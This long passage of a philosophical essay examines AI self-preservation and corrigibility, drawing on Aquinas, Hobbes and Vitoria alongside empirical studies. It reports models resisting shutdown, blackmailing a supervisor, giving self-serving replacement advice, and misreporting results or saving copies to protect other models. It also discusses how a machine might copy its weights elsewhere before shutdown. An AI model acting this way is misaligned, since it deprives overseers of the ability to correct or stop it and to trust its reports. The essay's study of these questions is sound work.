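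A defender can correctly reply that the paperclip agent has no other goal to restrain it, but the conclusion then depends on how narrow an agent's goals are. Thorstad thinks future systems are unlikely to have such narrow goals because they will understand their instructions too well. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. Its refusal is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real laboratories, but it does count against the idea that designers must express every goal as a crude formula.

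Thorstad's objection to the counting argument is stronger. He imagines an agent that values being off at 3, each of two places in the left-hand room at 2, and each of two places in the right-hand room at 1, so it shuts itself down. If the values of being off and of one place on the right were swapped, the agent would go to that place instead. But it acts on the values it has, so the possible swap doesn't affect what it does. Counting such rearrangements predicts behaviour only if training could just as easily have produced them.

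Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, whose work Thorstad discusses in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, assume something like this. In their model, training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations covered by training. In a new situation with many ways of staying on, few of those functions favour shutdown. Thorstad replies that someone who has learned not to steal other pets won't steal an unattended albino snake just because she has never seen one before, and that modern AI systems also generalise from features such as theft.

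He is right that equal probability is unrealistic. But generalisation can also lead a system to resist shutdown. A system rewarded for finishing long tasks despite crashes and blocked websites might treat a shutdown as one more obstacle. Counting reward functions can't settle whether training produces this disposition, so experiments are needed.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also asks what an agent would choose if its desires were random. He finds that an instrumentally rational agent would still tend to make choices that leave less to chance and that preserve its desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open. A particular future in which the agent is off is as likely to match a random desire as one in which it is on, so survival has no automatic advantage. Staying on gains an advantage when it leads to more possible futures, which is close to Turner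 and colleagues' point. Gallow doubts that the same reasoning favours disempowering people, partly because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin objects that these arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. He considers probabilistic accounts, on which an action promotes a goal by making it more likely, and accounts based on how well the action fits the goal, and concludes that neither supports the dangerous kind of convergence. One difficulty is that a probabilistic account must specify what the action is compared with. Staying on may make the coffee more likely than shutting down immediately would, but less likely than handing the job to a faster robot would. A defender can avoid choosing a baseline by having the agent rank all its options, but whether it then stays on depends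 on which options it has.

In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler criticise another item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of final goals. They argue that dropping a goal isn't a failure to take the means to one's goals, because the agent no longer has that goal. A robot that stops caring about coffee isn't irrational for failing to make any. The natural reply is that the robot still wants the coffee when it decides whether to allow the change, and can foresee the result. Likewise, someone who cares about babies would refuse Sekatskaya's Psychopathy Pill. In an online discussion of the timing problem, someone replying to critics accepts that an agent who thinks an act wrong may have a reason not to become someone who will do it. But that reason assumes moral realism, which the instrumental convergence thesis does not.

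The timing problem is less serious for self-preservation. A robot that is off has no goals to fail at, but any resistance would come before shutdown, while the robot still had the goal of delivering the coffee.

### The successor test

Suppose an agent's only goal is to map every cave in a mountain range, and it does not matter who makes the map. Its operators are considering three plans:

| Plan | Probability that the goal is reached |
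|---|---|
| The agent keeps running | 0.9 |
| The operators shut it down and don't replace it | 0.1 |
| A better successor with the same goal replaces it | 0.95 |

If the agent cares only about the map, it has a strong reason to avoid the second plan, which would cut the chance of success by 0.8. But under the third plan, it should prefer replacement to staying on, because replacement raises that chance by 0.05.

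A natural inclination would remain in the third case. The successor would be better, but the agent would no longer exist in it, just as Aquinas's donkey would no longer exist if it became a horse. An agent with this inclination could still accept being replaced. A surgeon who wants her patient to live will gladly hand the operation to a better surgeon. If the handover required her death, she might still agree, but she would have to overcome a reluctance that had nothing to do with the patient. The test is therefore whether the agent still has a reason against being shut down once its goal no longer supplies one.

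A theorem that Elliott Thornley proved in 2024, and that Thorstad explains, supports the prediction about the instrumental agent. It concerns an agent that can press its own shutdown button, prevent the button from being pressed, or do neither. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and doesn't mind having tampered with the button. Such an agent reliably prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen with the button unpressed, and reliably presses it if it prefers what would happen after shutdown. The cave-mapping agent would press the button as soon as it knew the successor was ready, perhaps before its operators had decided anything.

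Replacement also differs from shutdown as Turner and colleagues model it. They represent shutdown as one unchanging state, but when a successor takes over, the world goes on changing after the first agent has stopped. Thorstad makes a related point with an imaginary "Dreamland", a large network of states in which an agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sensible agent would presumably see that counting sheep in a thousand slightly different ways is hardly better than being off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its choice. A successor mapping caves would offer the first agent much more of what it values than Dreamland, even though the first agent would be off.

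The test needs some care, because an agent may also value its survival for its own sake, but only slightly. Let reaching the goal be worth 1 and let the agent's continued existence be worth an extra *w*. If the successor's existence doesn't count towards *w*, the agent accepts replacement when

0.95 > 0.9 + *w*

which means when *w* is less than 0.05. It would pass the test despite having a weak attachment to itself. A more sensitive test would offer a successor with exactly the same chance of success, 0.9. A purely instrumental agent would be indifferent, while an agent with any attachment to itself would prefer to stay on.

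Refusal isn't proof of a natural inclination either. The agent may suspect that the promised successor doesn't exist. If it believes the promise with probability *q*, and otherwise expects a shutdown without replacement, its chance of success under the third plan is

0.95*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*)

This exceeds 0.9 only if *q* is above about 0.94. An agent that was 90% sure of its operators' honesty would therefore resist for purely instrumental reasons. It would also resist if the successor had a different goal, such as selling the caves to a mining company. If the agent's goal were to map the caves itself, it would place no value on a successor's map. To use the test on a real system, researchers would have to establish what the system believed about the successor and whether its goal referred to the system itself.

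### Conditions of an imposed end

Fourie explains the instrumental reason with Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which is what must be so if a certain end is to be achieved. Aristotle's example is a saw, which must be made of something hard like iron if it is to cut wood. The necessity comes from the purpose people give the saw. Similarly, if designers give an AI system a goal that takes months to achieve in a place where computing power is scarce, the system may need to acquire computing power to achieve it, although nobody asked it to.

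This also fits self-preservation. A saw needs iron, but not any particular piece of iron. Similarly, the successor test shows that mapping the caves requires only that something capable of mapping them is running, whether the present agent or its successor. Aquinas's first inclination is different because it concerns the particular thing's own being.

Fourie separates such structural tendencies from accidental ones. Aristotle's example of chance is a man who goes to the market for another reason and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Similarly, an AI system's training, its user's request and a fault in a company's network might combine to produce behaviour that looks like self-preservation, even though the system's goal doesn't require it. A designer could remove structural tendencies by changing the goal or the environment, but could not foresee every coincidence that might produce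 accidental ones.

Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals rather than expect to eliminate them like software bugs. This seems too pessimistic about structural tendencies, since he also suggests shortening the period over which a system plans, so that acquiring resources and staying on become less necessary. A goal that ends at five o'clock gives a system no reason to be running at six. However, such a system can't be relied on for work that takes longer, which is often the work people want from an agent.

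### Appetites without reason

Acting for an instrumental reason seems to require planning, but a system might also keep itself running in a more animal way. Mullins (2025), in *Skynet Meets Planet of the Snakes*, argues that a machine could threaten humanity without being rational. Skynet is the computer system that makes war on people in the *Terminator* films. Mullins accepts a demanding Thomist account on which human beings have reason by sharing in God's being, so reason can't emerge from matter and no machine will ever have it. But he thinks the people who find this reassuring are wrong.

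Mullins imagines a planet where snakes have evolved behaviour found across the animal kingdom. They live in hierarchies, post lookouts, recognise individual humans and drive their prey into canyons where other snakes are waiting. They have killed every human there, guided by sense appetites, such as attraction to food and fear of danger, and not by reason or moral understanding. Mullins sees no philosophical obstacle to reproducing these appetites in a machine, with sensors in place of senses and learning algorithms in place of conditioning.

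Mullins therefore deals with machines that have no intellect, which Costa's reassurance did not cover. However, a machine that behaves like a snake might not have sense appetite as Aquinas understands it, since that requires perceiving something as attractive or harmful. Mullins says that such conditioning mimics sensible appetites. The imitation would be enough to make the machine dangerous without giving it Aquinas's second level of inclination.

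The thought experiment also doesn't show how likely such a machine is, because the snakes got their appetites from evolution. An essay published by Human Progress argues that machines will get such appetites only in the same way. In living things, genes spread by keeping their carriers alive long enough to reproduce, so natural selection favours a drive to survive. Exceptions such as the honeybee, which dies after stinging, fit this explanation. The essay compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals, in which people decide which animals reproduce and select for obedience. On this view, AI systems would become selfish only under blind selection, for example in a sealed factory where robots fought for the right to copy themselves.

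This argument against natural self-preservation in machines is plausible but less conclusive than it looks. Domestic animals still flee from fire because breeders started with animals that already had the drive to survive. Language models similarly start from human writing, which is full of people trying to stay alive. The essay accepts that models can imitate such people, and it regards a model's use of blackmail to avoid shutdown as role-play prompted by a contrived story. But a model that reliably played this role would still resist being replaced by a better successor, whatever its assigned goal.

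The essay also rejects instrumental convergence, but with weaker evidence. It points out that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it can't consider or prevent a shutdown. An agent that can read its operators' emails and change files on their servers can do both. The essay addresses this more directly when it proposes that developers give systems goals that apply only while the systems are running and that remain subject to further instructions. A system with such a goal would have no instrumental reason to resist shutdown. Developers would still have to get the system to learn that goal and not a simpler one, such as finishing the task.

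Copying without human control would bring natural selection back. Suppose a system escaped onto the internet and its copies varied slightly in how they responded to attempts to delete them. The copies that hid or moved would last longer and make more copies. After enough generations, most of the survivors might refuse to be replaced by a better successor, even if the first system had been built to accept one.

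## Tests of self-preservation in language models

Some language models keep working after someone tells them to stop. Researchers study this by giving a model a task that includes a shutdown notice, or a decision about its own replacement, and recording what it does. The same behaviour could have at least four explanations:

- A means to the task: the model carries on because stopping would leave its assignment unfinished. Its resistance should disappear if someone cancels the assignment or gives it to a better system.
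- Imitation of human writing: the model responds to a threat as a character in a story would. Its resistance should depend on the role and the drama of the scene.
- Confusion over instructions: the model can't tell whether the shutdown message is genuine, or which of two conflicting orders comes first. Clearer instructions should remove the resistance.
- A standing tendency: training has left the model disposed to keep itself running. Its resistance should survive changes of task and wording.

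These explanations overlap, since a model could acquire a standing tendency by learning from human writing. Only a standing tendency would be much like Aquinas's first inclination, and even that would come from training rather than from the model's nature.

### Arithmetic problems and a shutdown notice

Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which the models requested one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

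An added instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted in 67% of runs when instructed to allow shutdown even if this interrupted its work, and in 2% when instructed to prioritize shutdown over everything else.

Thorstad isn't surprised by the original rates, because the models had been told to finish a task and had no sign that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also cites Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, who gave three leading models clearer instructions, explaining that complying meant requesting the next problem as usual. The resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe and replace them, although a standing tendency toward self-preservation should have been clearest in that case.

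These results favour confusion as the explanation, but they don't rule out that the model stayed on to finish its task. Suppose an office worker with an urgent report to finish ignores the fire alarm until her manager says that alarms come first. She may have been unsure what to do, or she may have decided that finishing the report was worth the risk. The manager's order would get her out in either case. A model with that aim could likewise obey a clear order, and the difference between the two explanations would matter only when nobody had thought to give one.

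Grok 4's resistance is harder to explain by confusion alone, since the model usually resisted even after the researchers had addressed the conflict with its task. But its resistance nearly vanished under firmer wording, so it did not reflect a strong standing tendency. Newer models have replaced the three models that resisted most.

### The same upgrade from both sides

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistent advice instead of refusals. They generated 1,000 scenarios in which an organisation considers replacing one AI system with another, and gave each scenario to 23 models twice. They told the model once that it was the incumbent, the system already in use, and once that it was the candidate to replace it. The systems' test scores did not change between the two versions, and the candidate's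 average was up to five percentage points higher than the incumbent's.

Suppose the incumbent averages 79% and the candidate 81%. A model might reasonably think that two points justify the trouble of switching, or that they don't, but its answer shouldn't depend on which part it is playing. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which it does, in the self-serving direction:

self-preservation rate = (scenarios where the model says "keep" as incumbent and "switch" as candidate) ÷ (all scenarios)

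A model that always followed the scores would have a rate of 0%. One that chose by coin toss would have a rate of 25%, because it would output "keep" as incumbent half the time and "switch" as candidate in half of those cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning had the highest, 77.7%. Thirteen of the 23 models were above 40%. The rate didn't simply rise or fall with ability. GPT-5.1-Chat scored 20.3% and its more capable successor, GPT-5.2-Chat, 61.3%, while one of the weakest models, Mistral-Nemo, scored 76.9%. Answers from models in the incumbent role often cited integration costs or proven reliability that the prompt hadn't mentioned, but answers from the same models as candidates dismissed those costs.

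Some of this might be reasonable caution about switching, so Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to compare the two systems as outsiders. An ordinary version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, agreed with its judgement as an outsider in about 87% of scenarios when it played the candidate, but in only about 32% when it played the incumbent. The inconsistency therefore came mainly from the incumbent resisting replacement.

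Longer reasoning usually reduced the rate. For gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, it fell from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest. A version of Qwen trained to reason at length had a rate of 33.2%, compared with 76.6% for the ordinary version. The extra reasoning may help a model compare the scores or detect that it is being tested. One model's reasoning mentioned that the question might be a trick. However, when Migliarini and colleagues suppressed the internal signal for recognising a test in two models, neither model's rate went up, so there is no clear sign that test recognition was masking a stronger bias.

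They also added sentences to the prompt for the two versions of Qwen:

| Added information or instruction | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The researchers will compare the answer with a competitor's | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new model is a further-trained version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| The company's interests come before the model's | 48.3% | 27.4% |
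| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Presenting the successor as a continuation of the same system lowered the rate in both versions. The ordinary version's rate fell by 8.7 points, which is large compared with the variation between runs. The reasoning version's rate fell by 16.5 points, but this drop is less certain because that version's rate without any added sentence had a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs.

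The idea that the models preserve themselves only as a means to their task explains these results badly. Like the agent that cared only about the map of the caves, a model that cared only about the company's results would choose the better system whichever role it played, and wouldn't care whether the successor was a relative. Confusion doesn't explain the results well either, because Qwen could judge the same scores when it was in the role of an outsider.

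Imitation of people is a better explanation than a standing tendency toward self-preservation. The prompt gives the model a stake in the outcome, and people with a stake tend to argue for themselves. The researchers also invented the scores, so Qwen was never the system with an average of 79%. To explain the result, a standing tendency would have to apply to whatever identity a prompt supplied.

Migliarini and colleagues think something more robust is involved, because the ordinary version of Qwen still had a rate of 32.1% when the prompt told it to accept replacement. But the same instruction lowered the rate to 3.2% in the reasoning version, which comes from the same base model. The ordinary version's rate could have stayed higher because it failed to work through the instruction.

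A low rate doesn't prove that a model is impartial. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite reversal in 23.7% of scenarios, recommending the other model both when Claude was the incumbent and when Claude was the candidate. In a version of the test with real models' published scores, it usually accepted GPT-5 as its replacement, although GPT-5 scored 68.6% on a difficult science test and Claude scored 83.4%. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that safety training made it too deferential. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with newer models.

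### Blackmail and the protection of other models

Thorstad describes an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025 or earlier in crises of this kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this study and one other, and concludes that self-preservation in current models is only "weakly plausible". Some models reasoned about their value to the organisation rather than their own interests, which suggests that self-preservation was a means to an end. In the scenario, the model could also protect its goal only by doing something harmful. Given how contrived the story is,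 imitation is at least as likely an explanation as self-preservation.

Potter and colleagues (2026) found that models also protect one another. Their research institute's newsletter, Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), reports that the researchers gave seven models routine jobs, such as evaluating another AI system that would face shutdown if it scored badly. All seven sometimes protected the other system by misreporting its results, interfering with its shutdown or saving a copy of it. In some conditions they did so in up to 99% of runs. The researchers hadn't told the models to protect anything, but the models could learn from their working context that they had dealt with the other system before.

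Gemini 3 Pro rarely disabled its own shutdown when it was alone, but did so in 31% of runs when another model was present. According to *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, a 2026 paper that discusses these experiments, Gemini 3 Flash justified staying on by saying that its partner would otherwise lose a collaborator.

Protecting another system made the models do their assigned task worse, so it wasn't a means to that task, and it wasn't self-preservation either. Fortune (2026) quotes two possible explanations from the researchers. The models may be imitating patterns in human data, where people protect their families and even strangers, or they may have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". If that aversion held across many tasks, it would be a standing tendency, but one to spare others rather than to survive. Newer versions have replaced several of the models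 in this study, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) gives more direct evidence against a standing tendency to survive. In its experiment, five agents shared a lake and voted on laws for managing it, including a law that could remove one of them. The agent facing removal voted for that law 91% of the time when the researchers added one sentence to it, and 2.5% of the time when they added a different sentence.

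An appeal to communal duty was one thing that made these agents willing to go, and people's willingness to die also depends on the cause. An agent can therefore respond to reasons and still have an inclination to survive. But few people would change their minds so completely over one sentence, and the researchers found "almost no stable disposition to discover".

### Stopping in the middle of ordinary work

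Because dramatic scenarios can prompt dramatic responses, other researchers have tested models on routine office and programming work. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks, such as finishing an analysis before a company retired the computer the model was using. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that company policy usually prohibited.

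The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. The rate was 15.7 percentage points higher when the official procedure couldn't succeed than in the standard version of the tasks. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. These results support the view that the models took the shortcut as a means to completing the task, because they mostly broke the rules when they couldn't finish otherwise. However, 5.1% isn't a rate of self-preservation, because several of the shortcuts involved money or computing time rather than shutdown.

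*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested seven later models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. These succeed many of the models in the earlier experiments, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones. Biyani and colleagues took records of agents partway through programming tasks, inserted a request to stop, and recorded how each model responded. They used six wordings of the request at ten points in each record, and gave the models a way to check that the request came from their operator.

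Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on one collection of tasks, 3.6% on a second and 1.4% on a third, which consisted of real developers' conversations. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on the second collection. GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 stayed at or below 0.4% on all three.

Most of the models complied less often with requests to stop when they couldn't check who was asking. On the second collection, Fable 5's failure rate rose from 0% to 23.0%, and Qwen's reached 47.5%. Some of this caution is sensible, since an agent shouldn't obey every command it finds. Biyani and colleagues also hid requests to stop in files that the agents read while working. Fable 5 wrongly stopped for only one of 32 hidden requests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which complied with nearly all the genuine ones, stopped for 26. Much of Fable 5's apparent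 resistance was therefore probably doubt about the request's authority, which should be classified as confusion.

Doubt about whether a request is genuine can't explain every failure, since 60.8% of the failures on the developers' conversations came after the model had checked and learned that it was. In two responses, Kimi K3's reasons were about finishing a task rather than surviving. In one of the other trials, it confirmed a scheduled shutdown and asked to postpone it because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it. In another response, it treated a warning about its budget as a reason to work faster.

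Models' explanations are weak evidence of why they act, and in the first collection about half the failures came with no explanation. Comparing two of the wordings is more useful. One simply told the model to stop and not continue with the task. The other said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the model's changes. Neither mentioned shutting the model down. On the developers' conversations, the models failed to stop in 2.7% of trials with the plain order and 0.3% with the cancellation, as one would expect if they were carrying on to finish the work. But almost all of this difference comes from Qwen, which disobeyed the plain order 18.2% of the time.

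### Whether training can produce a standing tendency

Training can give a model a standing tendency even if the models in these experiments didn't have one. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short exchanges in which an assistant treats its continued operation as worth preserving. In one example, the assistant answers the question "Are you alive?" and then explains what would be lost if the model stopped running.

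The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios, with conversations of up to eight turns. The version trained on the most explicit examples showed the strongest self-preservation. In one conversation it argued clearly for staying on, but did not refuse or deceive anyone.

The training had taught the models to defend themselves by citing unfinished work, accumulated knowledge of the user and working relationships. A model with a standing tendency to preserve itself may therefore describe self-preservation as a means to its task. So Kimi K3's explanation of its repair is less informative than it seems, and tests that change the task or offer a successor are better evidence than a model's own explanation.

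Ordinary training may also push models toward self-preservation. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) cites a study by Perez and colleagues (2023) in which models that are now long out of date answered questionnaires. The more a model had learned from human feedback, the more often it expressed a preference for avoiding shutdown. Expressing this preference is very different from resisting shutdown, and imitation could explain the answers, but the result suggests that developers can strengthen such responses without meaning to.

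In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for training data that looks ordinary but changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They produced 6,575 datasets that each induce one of eight behaviours, including resistance to shutdown. They optimised the data for a very small model, but many of the datasets also affected larger models and models from other families.

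Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read a sample of the datasets and predict the side effects. The researchers were right in 63% of trials (guessing would have given 50%), and a leading language model was right in 86%. Because the team searched for datasets with side effects, the results don't show how often such datasets occur in normal training. But a developer who relied on people to read the training data could easily miss a dataset that made a model resist being switched off.

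## Aquinas's limits on self-preservation and the acceptance of shutdown

In New Advent's *Question 69. Sins committed against justice*, from the second half of the second part of the *Summa* (cited as "II-II"), Aquinas rejects an argument that a man condemned to death may fight his executioners. The argument is that everything in nature resists its own destruction, even things that can't feel, and that it seems lawful to do what nature inclines us to do. Aquinas answers that people have reason so that they can follow their inclinations "in accordance with the order of reason", not in every case.

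AI researchers want something similar from machines. They call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or helps its operators' attempts to correct it or turn it off. Today's language models usually stop when someone they can identify clearly orders them to, but researchers would like a design that gives a much more capable system a reason to stop too.

### Suicide, self-defence and the common good

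In II-II 64.5, part of a question translated as *Homicide*, Aquinas gives three reasons against suicide:

1. Everything naturally loves itself, keeps itself in being and resists what would destroy it. Suicide goes against this inclination and against the love that people owe themselves.
2. A part belongs to its whole, and each person is part of a community, so a suicide wrongs the community.
3. Life is a gift that remains in God's power. A person who kills himself is like a stranger who kills another man's servant, because he judges a matter that nobody entrusted to him.

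The first reason applies only to something with an inclination to continue existing. The other two depend on the agent belonging to someone, so a version of them applies to a machine. A company's AI system that deleted itself without permission would deprive the company of its property. But if the company wants to shut the system down, the same reasoning supports doing so, because the decision belongs to the company.

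In Article 7, on self-defence, Aquinas observes that one act can have two effects, of which the person intends only one. A man who fights off an attacker may intend only to save his own life, even if the attacker dies. But his defence is still wrong if he uses more violence than necessary. A shopkeeper who could stop a knife-wielding attacker by shutting a door may not shoot him. This rule would forbid a model from blackmailing its supervisor to avoid shutdown, but not from quietly changing a password, since it limits only how much force a defender uses. Aquinas needs another principle to explain why anyone should yield rather than defend himself.

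Aquinas finds one limit on self-preservation in the relation of a part to its whole. In *Whether an angel by natural love loves God* (I 60.5, CCEL), he notes that a hand moves into the path of a blow without deliberation to protect the body, and that a virtuous citizen likewise risks death for the state. Aquinas adds that this inclination would be natural to the citizen if he were a natural part of the city, which implies that he isn't one and needs virtue to do what the hand does by nature. In II-II 26.3, *Whether out of charity, man is bound to love God*, he says that every part loves the common good of the whole more than its own good, and that citizens sometimes accept harm to their property and themselves for its sake.

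Designers can build a machine to sacrifice itself for a larger whole automatically, like the hand, instead of through learned virtue, like the citizen. A fuse, for example, melts to protect a house's wiring. But an electrician has already decided what the fuse protects. An AI system might be part of a company, a hospital or a whole society, and a shutdown that helps the company may harm the hospital. A designer can't use the principle to decide which whole comes first.

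It also has harsh applications. In II-II 64.2, Aquinas compares executing a dangerous criminal to amputating a diseased limb. Morris (2023), in *St. Thomas Aquinas on Capital Punishment*, argues that Aquinas's case for the death penalty fails by his own account of human nature and the common good. Aquinas sets one firm limit in 64.6. He says that nobody may kill the innocent for the community's sake, because the lives of just people preserve the common good. A community therefore can't demand someone's death simply because the community would benefit.

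In his question on martyrdom in *The Summa Theologica* (II-II 124, 1947 English edition), Aquinas says that enduring death is praiseworthy only when a person does it for some good, such as faith or the love of God. It is then the greatest sign of love, because people value nothing in this life more than life itself. A machine with no attachment to its own operation gives up nothing comparable when it stops, so its shutdown may be useful but isn't a sacrifice.

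### The condemned prisoner

Aquinas's closest parallel to shutdown is II-II 69.4, where he asks whether a condemned man may defend himself. If the sentence is just, the prisoner may not resist, because the judge may lawfully use force to overcome his resistance, which makes it unjust for him to fight back. He may resist an unjust sentence, which Aquinas compares to "the violence of robbers", unless doing so would cause scandal and some grave disturbance.

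Aquinas holds that even a justly condemned man needn't do anything that would bring about his own death, such as staying in the place from which the guards will take him to execution, because the judge has sentenced him to suffer death, not to kill himself. He may walk out of an unlocked cell, but he may not strike the guard at the door. If he is sentenced to die by starvation, he may eat food that a friend smuggles in, because refusing it would amount to killing himself.

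Earlier articles in the question cover the accused man's conduct at trial. He must answer truthfully when the judge questions him according to law. If the judge asks for more than the law allows, the accused may stay silent but may never lie. He may appeal if he believes he has been treated unjustly, but not merely to delay a just sentence, since that would obstruct the judge and wrong the accuser.

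Francisco de Vitoria, a sixteenth-century Dominican who taught at Salamanca, also discussed these cases. In his *Lecture on Homicide*, he says that the starving prisoner is obliged to eat the food, not merely permitted to, and that a prisoner who can escape must do so. In his commentary on the *Summa*, however, he says only that the prisoner may escape, and he describes staying as patient acceptance of the punishment.

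Vitoria found it harder to decide whether a condemned man may drink poison himself, as Socrates did. In the commentary, he says it makes no difference under a just law whether the prisoner drinks it or someone pours it into his mouth. In the lecture, he leans the same way but hesitates, because nobody is obliged to inflict a punishment on himself. If that is right, perhaps a sentence can't require the prisoner's cooperation.

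These freedoms should worry anyone who wants to build a machine with an inclination to preserve itself and then restrain it with Aquinas's limits. The limits would forbid the machine to sabotage a proper shutdown, but they would allow it to copy its weights to another company's server the night before, the closest equivalent to a prisoner leaving an unlocked cell. On the view in Vitoria's lecture, the machine would have a duty to make that copy.

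### Hobbes on the right to resist

Hobbes gives the prisoner much more freedom to resist. In *Leviathan*, he argues that people give up rights only to gain some good for themselves, above all a more secure life. Nobody can gain that by agreeing to let others kill him, so a promise not to resist force with force is always void. Even a man whom the sovereign has justly condemned may fight back. Hobbes thinks everyone tacitly accepts this, since states send armed men to take criminals to execution even though the criminals had consented to the law.

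Hobbes agrees with Aquinas that a sovereign's command can't oblige a man to kill himself or go without food, but they disagree about whether a prisoner may resist the guards. Aquinas holds that the prisoner's resistance is unjust because the judge's force is just. Hobbes thinks the sovereign may kill the man and the man may resist, and that neither wrongs the other.

A machine built on Hobbes's model would therefore accept its operators' right to switch it off but still do everything it could to stop them. The operators' safety would depend entirely on their being stronger. They need not accept this arrangement. Hobbes's argument starts from people who already have lives to protect and who join a state to protect them, whereas a machine has no right to protect itself unless someone gives it one.

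### What researchers mean by corrigibility

Soares and colleagues (2015), whose conditions Thorstad summarises, asked for four things from a corrigible agent:

- It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

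The ban on deception resembles Aquinas's ban on lying to a judge. The duty to repair the means of shutdown goes well beyond anything he asks of a condemned prisoner.

The standard for submitting also differs. Aquinas's prisoner has to accept a sentence that is in fact just. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the work in *New paper* (2014), which quotes an abstract that calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". The machine therefore has to cooperate even if its creators are wrong that the intervention is corrective.

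In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) reduced the task to designing an agent that meets three conditions. The agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the button press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. An inert object meets the first two conditions well enough, so the difficulty lies in adding the third.

The difficulty follows from Thornley's first theorem, which implied that the cave-mapping agent would press its own shutdown button once a better successor was ready. Imagine instead a warehouse robot whose operators have a 50% chance of pressing its button. The robot can leave the button alone, block it, which cuts the chance to 10%, or press it, which raises the chance to 90%. Besides having transitive preferences, planning ahead and not minding having tampered with the button, the robot must meet three further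 conditions:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- It prefers a higher chance of an outcome it likes better.
- It doesn't care if probability shifts between outcomes to which it is indifferent.

If the robot prefers the outcome it expects from continuing to pack boxes, it blocks the button, because blocking gives it a 90% chance of that outcome, compared with 50% for leaving the button alone and 10% for pressing it. If it prefers the outcome it expects after shutdown, it presses the button, because pressing makes shutdown most likely. A preference between the two outcomes is enough to make the robot block or press the button, and a competent agent will normally have one.

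Thorstad replies with a story about his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but prefers to drop it once Thorstad asks him to. Thornley's theorem concerns what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. A request to stop is evidence that carrying on may be harmful. It may also lead an agent that cares about people's wishes to object to blocking the shutdown button, although the theorem assumes that the agent doesn't mind blocking it.

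The dog resembles Aquinas's guilty prisoner, who would rather live but should not resist a just sentence. This kind of conditional preference limits how an agent acts on an inclination without removing it. But Thorstad's reply works only for an agent that already cares about what people want, or at least learns from it. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that designers would need to train that specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after a clear warning. That seems right about extreme cases, but it is less reassuring about ordinary ones, where an agent might care about people's wishes and still think that finishing the job would please them more.

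### Stopping because an order is evidence

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) develops the idea that an order can be evidence of what the person giving it wants. It models a robot that aims to satisfy its user's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or let the user decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and that being off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of

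0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

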